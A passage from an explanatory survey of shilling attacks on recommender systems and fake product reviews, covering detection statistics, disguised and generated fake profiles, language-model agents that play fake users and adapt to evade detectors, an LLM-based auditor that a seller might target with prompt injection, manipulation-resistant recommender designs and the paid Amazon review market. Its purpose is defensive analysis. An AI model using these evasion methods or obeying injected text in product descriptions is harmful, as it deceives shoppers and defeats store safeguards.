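Here n̄ is the average number of ratings per user and the sum runs over all users k. The denominator is the same for everyone, so only the numerator affects how accounts rank. Length complements RDMA because it exposes attackers who dilute their target rating with many filler ratings. But attackers may lose little effectiveness by rating fewer items. When Sundar and colleagues simulated a random attack on the smaller MovieLens data set, with fake users equal to 3% of real ones, longer profiles put the target on fewer people's recommendation lists. The extra ratings apparently made the fake users less similar to real ones.

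All three statistics also flag honest people with unusual habits, so Burke and his colleagues added others, each designed to detect one kind of attack. One measures how closely an account's filler ratings follow each item's average, since hardly any real person agrees with the average about everything. Another measures the gap between the average rating an account gives its suspected targets and the average it gives its other items. In a segment attack, where the fake users give only 5s and 1s, the gap is 4 points, the largest possible on a 1-to-5 scale.

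Williams and his colleagues fed eight such statistics into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell fake accounts from real ones. The combination worked better than single statistics. But stores rarely have a reliable list of known fakes to train on, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks may miss kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

### Accounts that are too alike

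Bhaskar Mehta and Wolfgang Nejdl detected fake accounts without labelled examples by comparing all the accounts at once. Their method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a large table by finding the few patterns, called components, that explain most of its variation. In a table of film ratings, a component might be a tendency to like action films and dislike romances.

Each user gets a coefficient on each component, which shows how strongly that user's ratings follow the component's pattern. The detector treats a user's first two or three coefficients as coordinates and flags the users closest to the origin. People with pronounced tastes usually end up far from the origin. A fake user whose filler ratings are close to average and scattered over the whole catalogue follows none of the main patterns and lands near the origin, as do all the other fake users the attacker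 made in the same way. *Shilling Attack Detection* takes a related approach, mapping profiles by their filler ratings and then looking for clusters.

Shams and Leith tested the PCA method on two MovieLens data sets and a set of Netflix ratings. The attack size was 5%, and each fake user rated 10% of the films. When the filler came from the most popular 60% of films, PCA caught between 96% and 100% of random and average attacks. It did almost as well at other attack sizes and with longer or shorter profiles.

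These detection rates don't count the honest users who were wrongly flagged. Shams and Leith set PCA to flag a fixed 10% of all users. The smaller MovieLens set has 943 real users, so an attack size of 5% adds about 47 fakes, and PCA flags 99 accounts. Even if it catches every fake, the other 52 are honest users.

### An illustration: 100 fake accounts among 10,000

When fake accounts are rarer, a larger share of the accounts a detector flags are honest. Suppose a store has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the honest accounts. It flags 90 fake accounts and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are fake.

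In general, if a share p of accounts is fake, the detector catches a share d of the fakes, and it flags a share f of honest accounts, then:

Share of flagged accounts that are fake = p × d ÷ [ p × d + (1 − p) × f ]

This store would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of the flagged accounts to be fake. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, the honest accounts it flagged would still outnumber them almost five to one.

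A store that deleted every flagged account would therefore lose the ratings of nearly 500 customers to remove 90 fakes. It could instead ask flagged users for more proof that they are customers, or have staff check the accounts, but either option costs money and annoys people.

The detector's flags are more often correct where fakes are common. If 10% of the accounts were fake, about two thirds of those it flagged would be fake. A 10% share may be realistic for reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study for the UK Department for Business and Trade, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake.

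### Hiding among popular films

Real users mostly rate popular items, while a fake user whose filler items are chosen at random from the whole catalogue rates an odd collection of obscure ones. In 2009 Neil Hurley, Zunping Cheng and Mi Zhang described an average attack that takes its filler from popular items only. The fake users then have more rated items in common with real users, and PCA places them among the real users instead of near the origin.

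Shams and Leith measured how much this helps an attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that PCA detected as they narrowed the choice of filler.

| Data | Attack | Top 60% of films | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | Average | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | Random | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Average | 96% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
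| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Random | 100% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Netflix | Average | 100% | 98% | 25% | 0% |
| Netflix | Random | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0% |

The attacker needs to know only which films are popular, as in a bandwagon attack. The disguise doesn't seem to weaken the attack. *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on three sets of Amazon ratings. An average attack with popular filler put the target on more people's top-10 lists than an ordinary average attack did, on all three data sets and for both of the recommenders that used only ratings.

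Popular filler does not evade a detector that checks the target item's ratings instead of the fake user's whole profile. One such method flags ratings far from the recommender's predictions. It detected every average attack in the smaller MovieLens set, even with popular filler. But when the fake users gave the target a 4 instead of a 5, the method's detection rate fell to 51% for average attacks and 19% for random ones.

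Shams and Leith designed a detector to withstand both tricks. It works on recommenders that use matrix factorisation, which represents each item as a short list of numbers called a vector. The detector recalculates the item's vector after each new batch of ratings and measures its distance from a group of users with similar tastes. If the distance grows by more than a set amount, the detector discards the batch before the recommender learns from it. When attackers used popular filler and a target rating of 4, the detector still caught 86% of average attacks and 65% of random ones in the smaller MovieLens set.

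The method's false-alarm rate was under 10% at roughly that level of detection, but rose to about 35% when it caught nearly all the disguised attacks. The method also needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings of the item from each group of users, so a new product is unprotected until it has them. It also misses attack sizes below 1%. Shams and Leith consider such attacks too weak to matter, which may be true of the recommender they tested. But against Lam and Riedl's user-based recommender, 25 fake users, or 0.3%, raised predictions by a full point.

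### Generated profiles

Random, average and bandwagon attacks follow simple rules, which leave patterns that a detector can find. Later attackers trained software on real ratings to produce the fake profiles. Some used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake profiles and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known attack of this kind tends to produce repetitive profiles that are easy to detect.

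Qiao and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for making pictures. It learns to turn random noise into plausible users, guided by the target item and by a real person who has interacted with that item. During training, a penalty pushes the fake users apart so they don't form a tight cluster. The fake users each rate no more items than an average user, so checks on profile length don't catch them. Qiao and colleagues report that adding about 1% as many fake users as real ones promoted the target better than earlier attacks, and that the fakes were harder to detect.

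The attacker needs a lot of data for this, since the model trains on a quarter of the site's recorded interactions. A seller who cannot get that data can now use a language model to generate realistic behaviour instead.

### Fake users run by language models

In the attack that Gu and colleagues call AgentSA, a language model plays each fake user. It starts from the target product and invents a person who would plausibly want it, giving them an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. The model then picks other products that suit this person, and rates and reviews them. A memory of earlier choices keeps the fake user's behaviour consistent. The attacker doesn't need the site's rating data.

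The fake users' reviews of other products also mention features that those products share with the target. A recommender that uses review text may treat people who like those products as likely buyers of the target. On Amazon book data, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones, AgentSA put the target in the top-10 lists of 1.12% of users in one such recommender, compared with 0.72% without the written reviews.

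Gu and colleagues tested two detectors on AgentSA and six older attacks, and both did worst against AgentSA. The detectors used only ratings, and Gu and colleagues did not address whether a detector could recognise the reviews as machine-written.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* reported a very different result for the same attack. It tested five other detectors on AgentSA, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. The F1 score combines the share of fakes that a detector catches (recall) with the share of flagged accounts that are fake (precision), and a perfect detector scores 1. According to the paper, the detectors did well because AgentSA creates its fake users separately but from the same instructions, so each looks realistic but they resemble one another as a group. The two detectors designed to find groups of fake users did best.

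In the paper's own attack, AGAS, a coordinating model monitors how the recommender responds and assigns each fake user a role in every round. Some promote the target, others behave like ordinary customers, and the rest stay inactive. If the site seems to be filtering the fake ratings, the coordinator slows the attack down and replaces the accounts most likely to attract attention. In one test, AGAS raised the share of users with an unpopular film in their top ten from 0.18% to 4%, about three times AgentSA's result.

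The same five detectors scored only 0.29 to 0.35 against AGAS. These scores call for some caution, because the detectors judged only 33% to 40% of accounts correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Together with the precision and recall, that accuracy implies that about half of the accounts in the test were fake and that the detectors flagged more than half of the genuine ones. Being fooled by AGAS would not explain those false alarms, since a fooled detector would have called most accounts genuine. The test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a store would face where 1% of accounts are fake, but it does give a reason to doubt that detectors built for fixed attacks can cope with one that changes as it runs.

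### A language model as auditor

Defenders can use language models too. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one to judge whether the items in an account's history could plausibly belong to one person. A film fan's history usually has some logic to it, which the randomly chosen filler in a fake account's history lacks.

Having the language model read every account would be expensive, so the system first selects suspects. It uses PCA to find accounts that are very similar to another account, and adds those with an unusually large share of unpopular items. It then gives the language model the titles and descriptions of the items each suspect has interacted with, and some background on how real users behave. Llama 3 70B, a large open model, scored each suspect from 1 to 5, and the system treated those scoring below 3 as fake.

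Li and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SemanticShield, with 1.5 billion parameters, specifically to detect fake accounts. They rewarded it for correct classifications and penalised it more for missing a fake account than for flagging a real user.

Their tests used attack sizes of 1%, so the arithmetic from the 10,000-account store applies almost directly. The table below gives averages over six attacks on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 real users and 60 fake ones. The last column is calculated from the other two.

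| Detector | How it works | Fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Finds accounts that are too alike | 21% | 16.8% | 1% |
| GAGE | Looks for groups of accounts | 40% | 24.9% | 2% |
| DGA-MFCA | Looks for accounts acting together | 59% | 10.1% | 5% |
| CBS | Traces how suspicious behaviour spreads | 95% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | Reads the account's items | 93% | 0.7% | 56% |
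| SemanticShield | Reads the account's items, after special training | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

CBS and the untrained Llama model caught nearly the same share of fake accounts, but a much larger share of the accounts Llama flagged were fake, because it flagged fewer than half as many honest users. SemanticShield did nearly as well on a news-reader dataset. Among Amazon clothing customers, SemanticShield flagged 0.5% of honest users, so about a third of the accounts it flagged would be honest at an attack size of 1%.

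SemanticShield had trained on fake users from the same six attack methods, which gave it an advantage over the older detectors. Li and colleagues also tested it on two methods it had not trained on, and it caught at least 97% of those fakes, but neither method uses a language model to play the fake users. AgentSA chooses items to suit an invented person, so its histories may have the kind of logic that the auditor checks for. CBS comes from the same 2015 paper as one of the two detectors that did worst against AgentSA, so its 95% may also drop against AgentSA. The auditor also reads product titles and descriptions, so a seller might try prompt injection.

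Different tests of the same method can produce very different detection rates. Li and colleagues' PCA detector caught none of the fake users from the PoisonRec attack on this MovieLens set. In the AGAS paper, a PCA detector based on the same work by Mehta and Nejdl caught 75% of PoisonRec's fake users on a MovieLens set of the same size. The results evidently depend on the details of the test, so operators would have to test a detector on their own data before relying on it.

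### Telling generated reviews from real ones

The statistics so far use ratings and account histories, not the text of reviews. Meng and colleagues tested whether people can tell a fake review by reading it. They showed 300 people 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had studied how real customers write and asked the model to imitate them, including their typing mistakes.

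People correctly judged whether a review was fake 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and were particularly likely to be fooled by fake negative ones. A seller who posts fake negative reviews of a competitor's product may therefore fool shoppers more easily than one who posts fake praise of their own.

The language models that Meng and colleagues tested as judges did no better than people, and in some cases worse. They made different mistakes from people, tending to accept most reviews as real and relying on superficial features such as length. An AI shopping assistant with the same tendency would tend to accept planted reviews as real.

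The test was small, and all the fakes came from one model. Some of the "real" reviews could also have been fake, since they came from Amazon, where sellers sometimes buy reviews. Newer models may be better at spotting fakes, but they are probably also better at writing them. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a specially trained detector did well on generated reviews that people could not recognise as fake, but also other work suggesting that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. They conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof that the reviewer bought the product.

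### Who can see each signal

A store can compute every statistic in this section, while an outside assistant usually sees only the reviews of a few products. Shams and Leith note that Amazon and Goodreads also display a user's ratings and reviews of other items. An assistant could use those pages to check one reviewer's history, but it would need many other users' histories to know what is normal. The wording of the review is the easiest signal for an outside assistant to get, but Meng and colleagues found it almost useless to an untrained judge.

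| Signal | Data it needs | The store | An outside assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other raters (RDMA) | The account's ratings, and the average and number of ratings for each item | Yes | Partly, if the site shows the reviewer's other ratings |
| Similarity to nearest neighbours | The ratings of all accounts | Yes | No |
| Unusual profile length | The number of ratings per account | Yes | Partly, if reviewer pages are public, but not the average for the site |
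| Accounts that are too alike (PCA) | The full table of ratings | Yes | No |
| A burst of ratings for one item | The dates of the item's ratings | Yes | Partly, from the dates on published reviews |
| Groups of accounts that rate the same items, which can also point to sellers who buy reviews | Which accounts rated which items | Yes | Partly, from public reviewer pages |
| Whether an account's items suit one person (SemanticShield) | The account's history and the item descriptions | Yes | Partly, if the history is public |
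| Proof of purchase | Order records | Yes, for its own sales | Only as a label, if the site publishes one |
| Wording of the review | The text | Yes | Yes |

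## Recommenders built to limit the influence of fake raters

Some researchers have designed recommenders that accept every account but limit how much its ratings can affect recommendations, so the store doesn't need to know which accounts are fake. Several of these designs come with a mathematical proof that holds whatever ratings the attacker chooses, so making fake accounts look more genuine doesn't defeat them. The proofs have conditions, though, and the protection also reduces the influence of some honest ratings.

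### The influence limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan introduced the influence limiter in 2007. They borrowed the idea from prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and gain or lose money depending on whether they moved the price towards the right answer. In the influence limiter, raters gain or lose influence instead. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, their short letter from September 2008, describes how it works.

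The system protects one person at a time, such as Alice, or a group who all get the same recommendations. Ratings for an item arrive one after another, and the recommender records how far each one moved its prediction for Alice. If Alice later rates the item, the recommender can calculate whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to her opinion or further from it.

Each rater's reputation is the total of these effects, plus a small starting allowance. The recommender scales down the rater's next rating so that, even if it is completely wrong, the harm it does can't exceed the rater's reputation. A new account has only the starting allowance, so its first ratings hardly count.

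The operator sets the allowance by choosing n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage the operator will tolerate. Every account starts with an allowance of c/n. No account can do more net harm than its allowance, so n fake accounts together can't do more than c.

### Four rounds with a patient attacker

Suppose Alice either likes a book (1) or doesn't (0), and the recommender predicts the chance that she will like it. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and her verdict, so a completely wrong prediction has an error of 1. The operator chooses n = 10 and c = 1, which gives each new account a reputation of 0.1.

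In this simplified version, the prediction for every book starts at 0.5. Without a limiter, a good rating would move it to 1 and a bad one to 0. With the limiter, the prediction moves a fraction of that distance, and the fraction equals the rater's reputation, capped at 1. Eve's fake account rates three books honestly to build its reputation and then praises Eve's own book, which Alice will dislike.

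| Book | Alice's verdict | Fake account's rating | Reputation before | New prediction | Change in error | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Likes it | Good | 0.100 | 0.55 | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| B | Dislikes it | Bad | 0.148 | 0.43 | −0.068 | 0.216 |
| C | Likes it | Good | 0.216 | 0.61 | −0.096 | 0.312 |
| Eve's book | Dislikes it | Good | 0.312 | 0.66 | +0.180 | 0.132 |

The three honest ratings reduced the error by 0.212 in total, and the dishonest one increased it by 0.180. Alice's predictions are therefore slightly more accurate overall than if Eve had never opened the account. The account has also lost more than half of its reputation, so Eve has to start earning influence again.

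Eve may still be satisfied, because the prediction for her own book rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The limiter restricts the total damage across all items but doesn't protect any particular one. If Eve instead had ten new accounts praise her book at once, they would raise its prediction to 0.83. That increases the error by 0.43, well within the permitted total of 1. With c set at 0.1, the same ten accounts could raise the prediction only to 0.55.

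Resnick and Sami deliberately limited the total because a fixed limit on what anyone can do to a single item would also restrict raters who have been right many times. The influence limiter instead lets those raters gain influence.

### What the guarantee covers

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c in immediate damage, summed over all items. They prove that the influence limiter meets this definition under "mild technical assumptions" about the attacker's strategy. The proof doesn't require any minimum number or share of honest raters. The influence limiter also gives people who want influence a reason to rate honestly, because they gain it by rating accurately.

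The limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect on the current prediction, but a false rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that this is a bigger threat in a recommender than in a market, because recommenders usually use a well-known formula, so an attacker can work out the later effects in advance.

The limiter also learns only from items that Alice later rates. If fake accounts give a good book low ratings, she may never read it, and the recommender has nothing to compare their ratings with. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as a problem for future work. The bias probably makes nuke attacks harder to punish than push attacks, since a successful push attack leads Alice to try the item and find out it is bad.

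### The cost to honest raters

An honest newcomer also starts with a reputation of c/n, so the recommender ignores most of what their first ratings could have contributed. In the example above, an account that is always right needs seven ratings to reach full influence. The account would need 13 if its starting reputation were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and 19 if it were 0.001. Each tenfold reduction adds six ratings because reputation grows by a roughly constant percentage while it is small.

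Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the total information the limiter discards from a rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c, however many items the person rates. The loss is minor for someone who rates hundreds of books, but a customer who rates three and never returns will not have reached full influence.

In 2008 they showed that a better design could not avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, an (n, c)-robust recommender has to discard Ω(log(n/c)) information from every genuine rater, meaning that the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm. No such system can therefore improve on the influence limiter by more than a constant factor.

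The proof considers fake accounts that rate at random. Suppose 1,000 of them guess whether Alice will like each book, with an even chance of being right. About one of the 1,000 will get the first ten books right by luck, and will then look just like an honest reader who shares her taste. Among a million such accounts, about one will get the first 20 right. A recommender that has to withstand more fakes must therefore wait longer before it trusts anyone, including the honest reader.

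No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake identities, because guarding against all of them would mean discarding everything genuine raters contribute.

### Trust on a news-voting site

DSybil, a 2009 defence by Yu, Shi and colleagues, gets closer to that limit by making an assumption about honest people. *DSybil* considers sites like Digg, where users voted for news stories they found interesting. On such sites perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item, so a fairly small group of sybils (false identities run by a single party) can outvote them.

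DSybil gives a voter more trust when that voter's choices turn out well for the user, and less when they turn out badly. But sybils can earn trust by voting honestly for a while, as Eve's account did. DSybil therefore stops increasing its trust in any voter when the voters a user already trusts are providing enough help. Sybils gain no trust by voting for stories the user would have found anyway.

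This works because a few honest people on these sites vote far more than everyone else, and together they cover most of the good items. Yu and colleagues define the dimension D as the smallest number of users needed to cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%. They proved that the number of bad recommendations a user follows is O(D log M), where M is the largest number of sybils voting on any one item. Because of the logarithm, going from a million sybils to a billion raises this bound about as much as going from a thousand to a million.

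Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg. About 12% of its recommendations were bad when each story had up to 10 billion sybil votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 6% for someone who had used the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4% for someone who had used it for a month. They concluded that how long honest users stay matters far more than how many there are.

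DSybil needs frequent, quick feedback, like that on Digg, where a typical user might read 20 stories a day and could judge each one within minutes. It also handles only items that are simply good or bad. Its designers say it can't yet be used for sites like Amazon, where people expect a finer scale, such as five-star ratings.

### Why neighbours are easy to fake

Another approach is to change the prediction formula so that the recommender learns from its mistakes. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) shows why nearest-neighbour recommenders often fail to learn from their mistakes.

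In their example, every honest customer likes the odd-numbered products and dislikes the even-numbered ones, but has rated only some of them. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills in the missing ratings with the opposite of what the customer would have given, so half of all profiles are fake. A customer named Alice then rates the products in order, and the recommender looks for the profiles that agree most with hers.

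Each time the recommender predicts Alice's opinion of an odd-numbered product, her nearest neighbours fall into three equal groups: honest customers who like the product, fake copies of those customers, and fakes that have filled in a missing rating with a false dislike. The recommender predicts a 2/3 chance that she will like the product, when the correct probability is 1. The prediction never improves, because each new rating from Alice eliminates honest and fake neighbours at the same rate.

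Yan and Van Roy compared this with a class of methods they call linear, which treat the ratings as evidence about what kinds of customers exist. A linear method trained on honest and fake profiles together learns a weighted average of what it would learn from each set alone. As Alice rates more products, her resemblance to the honest customers becomes clearer, and the method gives the fake profiles less weight.

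For instance, if 10% of profiles are fake and each of Alice's ratings is twice as likely under the honest pattern as under the fake one, the fake profiles have about 5% of the weight after one rating and about 0.3% after five.

For any linear method, Yan and Van Roy proved that:

Distortion ≤ (1 ÷ m) × ln[ 1 ÷ (1 − s) ]

Here m is the number of products Alice has rated and s is the share of profiles that are fake. Distortion is the average difference between the predictions with and without the fakes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The bound holds even if the attackers work together and know every honest rating.

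A second formula puts this in terms of ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction is at most:

√( [ 1 ÷ (2m) ] × ln[ 1 ÷ (1 − s) ] )

If 10% of profiles are fake and Alice has rated 22 products, the change is below 0.05, which is a fifth of a star on a scale of 1 to 5. If half are fake, the change is at most 0.06 once she has rated 100 products. In the neighbour example, where half the profiles were also fake, the corresponding figure stays at 0.24 no matter how many products she rates.

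Yan and Van Roy also tested three recommenders on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They used 4,000 real users and added enough fake ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total, each promoting the same 250 films. A linear method, and another that becomes approximately linear with enough data, always stayed within the bound, but the neighbour method far exceeded it. Even without an attack, the neighbour method was the least accurate of the three when users had rated many films, so limiting manipulation didn't reduce accuracy in that case. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own recommender.

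The bound is an average over all the products Alice has rated, which is a serious limitation if a seller cares about only one. The total distortion, which is the average multiplied by m, doesn't shrink as she rates more products, and in principle all of it could fall on a single product. With 10% fake profiles, that product's prediction could change by up to 0.23, or about nine tenths of a star. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they don't guarantee that any particular product will escape significant influence.

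They also considered measuring damage to the top of the recommendation list, but rejected this because it is hard to analyse mathematically. Lam and Riedl's MovieLens results suggest that an attack matters most in its effect on that list.

### Taste groups and robust averages

Many model-based recommenders, which learn a summary of the ratings in advance, also seemed safer than neighbour methods. One uses probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which assumes that each person belongs partly to several hidden taste groups. It learns the groups from the ratings and predicts Alice's opinion from the groups she belongs to. Fake users who all rate alike may end up in a group of their own, where they have little effect on the predictions for her.

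PLSA held up better than neighbour methods against the standard attacks. Yan and Van Roy point out that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about that data, PLSA behaves like a linear method, which would help explain those results.

However, *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) argues that model-based recommenders had looked robust only because nobody had designed an attack for them. It describes an attack on models that sort users into clusters. The fake profiles have little in common, so they don't collect in one cluster. They are also easy to hide from PCA detection, which looks for accounts that are too alike. Item-based recommenders had also been considered safe until the segment attack appeared.

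Another defense, from robust statistics, is to replace the ordinary average, which gives every rating the same weight, with an M-estimator, which reduces the effect of ratings far from the rest. The median is a simple M-estimator. If nine readers give a book a 2 and one fake account gives it a 5, the average rises to 2.3 but the median stays at 2.

Researchers built M-estimators into matrix factorisation in 2007, hoping that the model would disregard fake ratings as outliers. The new recommender could predict more accurately than existing ones, but the M-estimators did not make its recommendations significantly more stable. One likely reason is that fake ratings aren't always outliers. The filler ratings in an average attack are close to normal by design, and on a little-known item the fakes may be in the majority. If seven honest users give a film a 2 and 13 fake users give it a 5, the median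 is 5 and the honest ratings look like outliers.

### Recommending by vote

A more recent method, *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trains many separate recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and recommends the items chosen by the largest number of them. It does not try to judge the ratings. If 1% of accounts are fake, a random sample of 50 users has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the attack does not affect the recommender trained on it. For a sample of 500, the chance is below 1%.

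For a given maximum number of fake users, PORE calculates how many items on a person's recommendation list are certain to stay there, whatever ratings the fake users give. In tests on three MovieLens data sets without an attack, its recommendations were about as good as a standard recommender's.

Jia and colleagues designed PORE to resist attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, but a seller promoting one product needs only one place on a user's list. If PORE guarantees nine of the ten items on that list, the seller's product could still take the tenth place.

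### What an assistant would need

Each of these guarantees depends on information that the operator of a recommender usually has:

| Method | What it limits | What it has to know about raters | Feedback it needs | Limit on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence limiter | Total immediate damage to one shopper's predictions | Which past ratings came from the same account | The shopper's own later ratings | A maximum number of accounts |
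| DSybil | Bad items one user consumes | Which past votes came from the same account | Whether each chosen item was good | A loose cap on votes per item |
| Linear methods | Average change in predictions | Each rater's whole profile | The shopper's own ratings, preferably many | A known share of profiles |
| PORE | Changes to one shopper's list | Each rater's whole profile | None | A maximum number of accounts |

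An AI shopping assistant that reads anonymous reviews on the web lacks most of this. It may see a first name or a username, but it can't tell whether the person who praised a vacuum on one site also reviewed a kettle on another. An influence limiter would therefore have to treat every reviewer as a newcomer, and even honest reviewers could never earn more than the starting allowance.

Feedback is also scarce. Alice might rate dozens of books a year, but she buys a vacuum once every several years, and its battery may fail long after the assistant recommended it. Unless she reports back, the assistant gets no information about which reviews were right. Even if she does, it has no record of how much each review contributed to its answer. An influence limiter's formula gives each rating's contribution directly, while the developer of an assistant would have to rerun the model many times, leaving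 out a different review each time.

The missing limit on fakes is the hardest to replace. Requiring a payment card for each account would make fakes more expensive, but Yan and Van Roy note that it would intrude on people's privacy and drive users away from sites that don't sell anything. An outside assistant can't control who opens an account on the sites it reads, so it can't set a realistic value for n. Resnick and Sami's result applies to recommenders that combine ratings, but similar reasoning applies to anonymous reviews. If there could be any number of fakes and nothing else distinguishes them from honest reviews, the only completely safe policy is to ignore all anonymous reviews.

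Amazon is in a better position because it can follow the accounts whose reviews its assistant reads for years and can see which products customers return. An outside assistant could keep a similar record for publications, since a magazine that tests vacuums keeps its name and publishes many recommendations that later prove right or wrong.

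## The market for fake Amazon reviews

Amazon's records of its reviewers and their purchases should hinder someone like Eve, but sellers get around them by paying real customers for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) observes sellers recruiting these customers and tracks the products' ratings and sales afterward. The figures below come from the August 2021 draft, and *Marketing Science* published the final version in 2022.

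### How sellers recruited and repaid reviewers

Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 such groups on a typical day. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, though many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

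A seller posted a picture of the product, and an interested member bought it on Amazon at the normal price. After the member posted a five-star review, the seller refunded the money through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted customers in the United States who had written reviews before, and they encouraged long reviews with photos. Many reviewers never used or even opened the product. Amazon still labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase" because they had bought the product.

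A hired reviewer is a real person who already has a history on the site, and so doesn't need the filler ratings that fake users in the MovieLens experiments needed to look real.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and traced about 1,500 products. Nearly all came from third-party sellers, and almost none of those sellers were well-known brands. He et al. found US trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of these belonged to sellers in China, mostly in Shenzhen or Guangzhou.

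Most of the products had been on sale for months and had good ratings. When He and colleagues first saw a seller recruiting, the median product had been on Amazon for 156 days and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were less than a month old. Sales had typically been falling for several weeks before the campaign began, so sellers seem to have bought reviews mainly to revive a product. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

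### What one fake review costs

The seller gets most of the refunded price back, because Amazon pays out for the sale as usual. He and colleagues calculate the cost of one review as:

Cost = P × (1 − λ + τ + f + c) + commission

Here P is the product's price, λ is the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, τ is sales tax, f is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's share of the sale. Making the product costs a share 1 − λ of the price. Each extra sale to a genuine customer earns the seller P × (λ − c).

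Suppose a $25 product costs $15 to make, sales tax is 6.56%, PayPal's fee is 2.9% and Amazon's share is 8%. One fake review then costs the seller $19.37 and each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for a cheaply made product than for a better-made one at the same price. He et al. note that many cheap imports have such large margins that roughly one extra sale is enough. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

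### What happened to ratings and sales

The table compares the products' results with their earlier ones, adjusting for changes in 2,714 competing products where data existed. The percentages are converted from the logarithms in the draft. Lower numbers are better for sales rank and search position.

| Measure | First two weeks of the campaign | Next few weeks | After recruiting stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
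| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | No clear change | Fell below its level before the campaign |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% | Fell |
| Sales rank | −23% | −22% | Rose again as sales fell |
| Place in search results | −34% | −35% | Stayed better for at least two months |

Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since sellers also tended to cut prices and buy more advertising during a campaign.

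To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time and got little or no increase in reviews for their money. He and colleagues compared these products with others whose campaigns began at other times. The sales rank of the 74 products worsened by 22%. Products that kept their reviews ended up with a rank number about 31% lower than if they had followed the same path. (The draft gives this gap as 45.5%, measured from the lower number.) The comparison group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, although the two groups were matched to reduce these differences. When the researchers repeated the test with false deletion dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later, the effect disappeared, as it should.

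Products less than four months old with eight or fewer reviews gained more sales than the others. Lam and Riedl likewise found that films with few ratings were the easiest to push into recommendation lists.

Sales fell once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their campaigns began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaigns ended. He and colleagues conclude that sellers mostly used fake reviews to hide poor quality. The MovieLens experiments could not show this kind of correction because they ended with the recommendation, and nobody went on to watch the film. On Amazon, buyers drawn in by a push attack can complain, but only after they have paid for the product.

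### What Amazon deleted

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, after an average of more than 100 days and a median of 53. Most campaigns lasted less than a month, so an AI shopping assistant that read the product page during a campaign would have found most of the fake reviews still there.

Proof of purchase did little to distinguish the reviews Amazon deleted from those it kept, since 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the rest were verified purchases. This is a problem for Meng and colleagues' proposal that review sites rely on trustworthy purchase verification. Verification only proves that someone bought the product, and these sellers willingly paid for purchases. It does stop a seller from posting thousands of machine-written reviews for free, because each one requires a purchase.

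### Finding review buyers through shared reviewers

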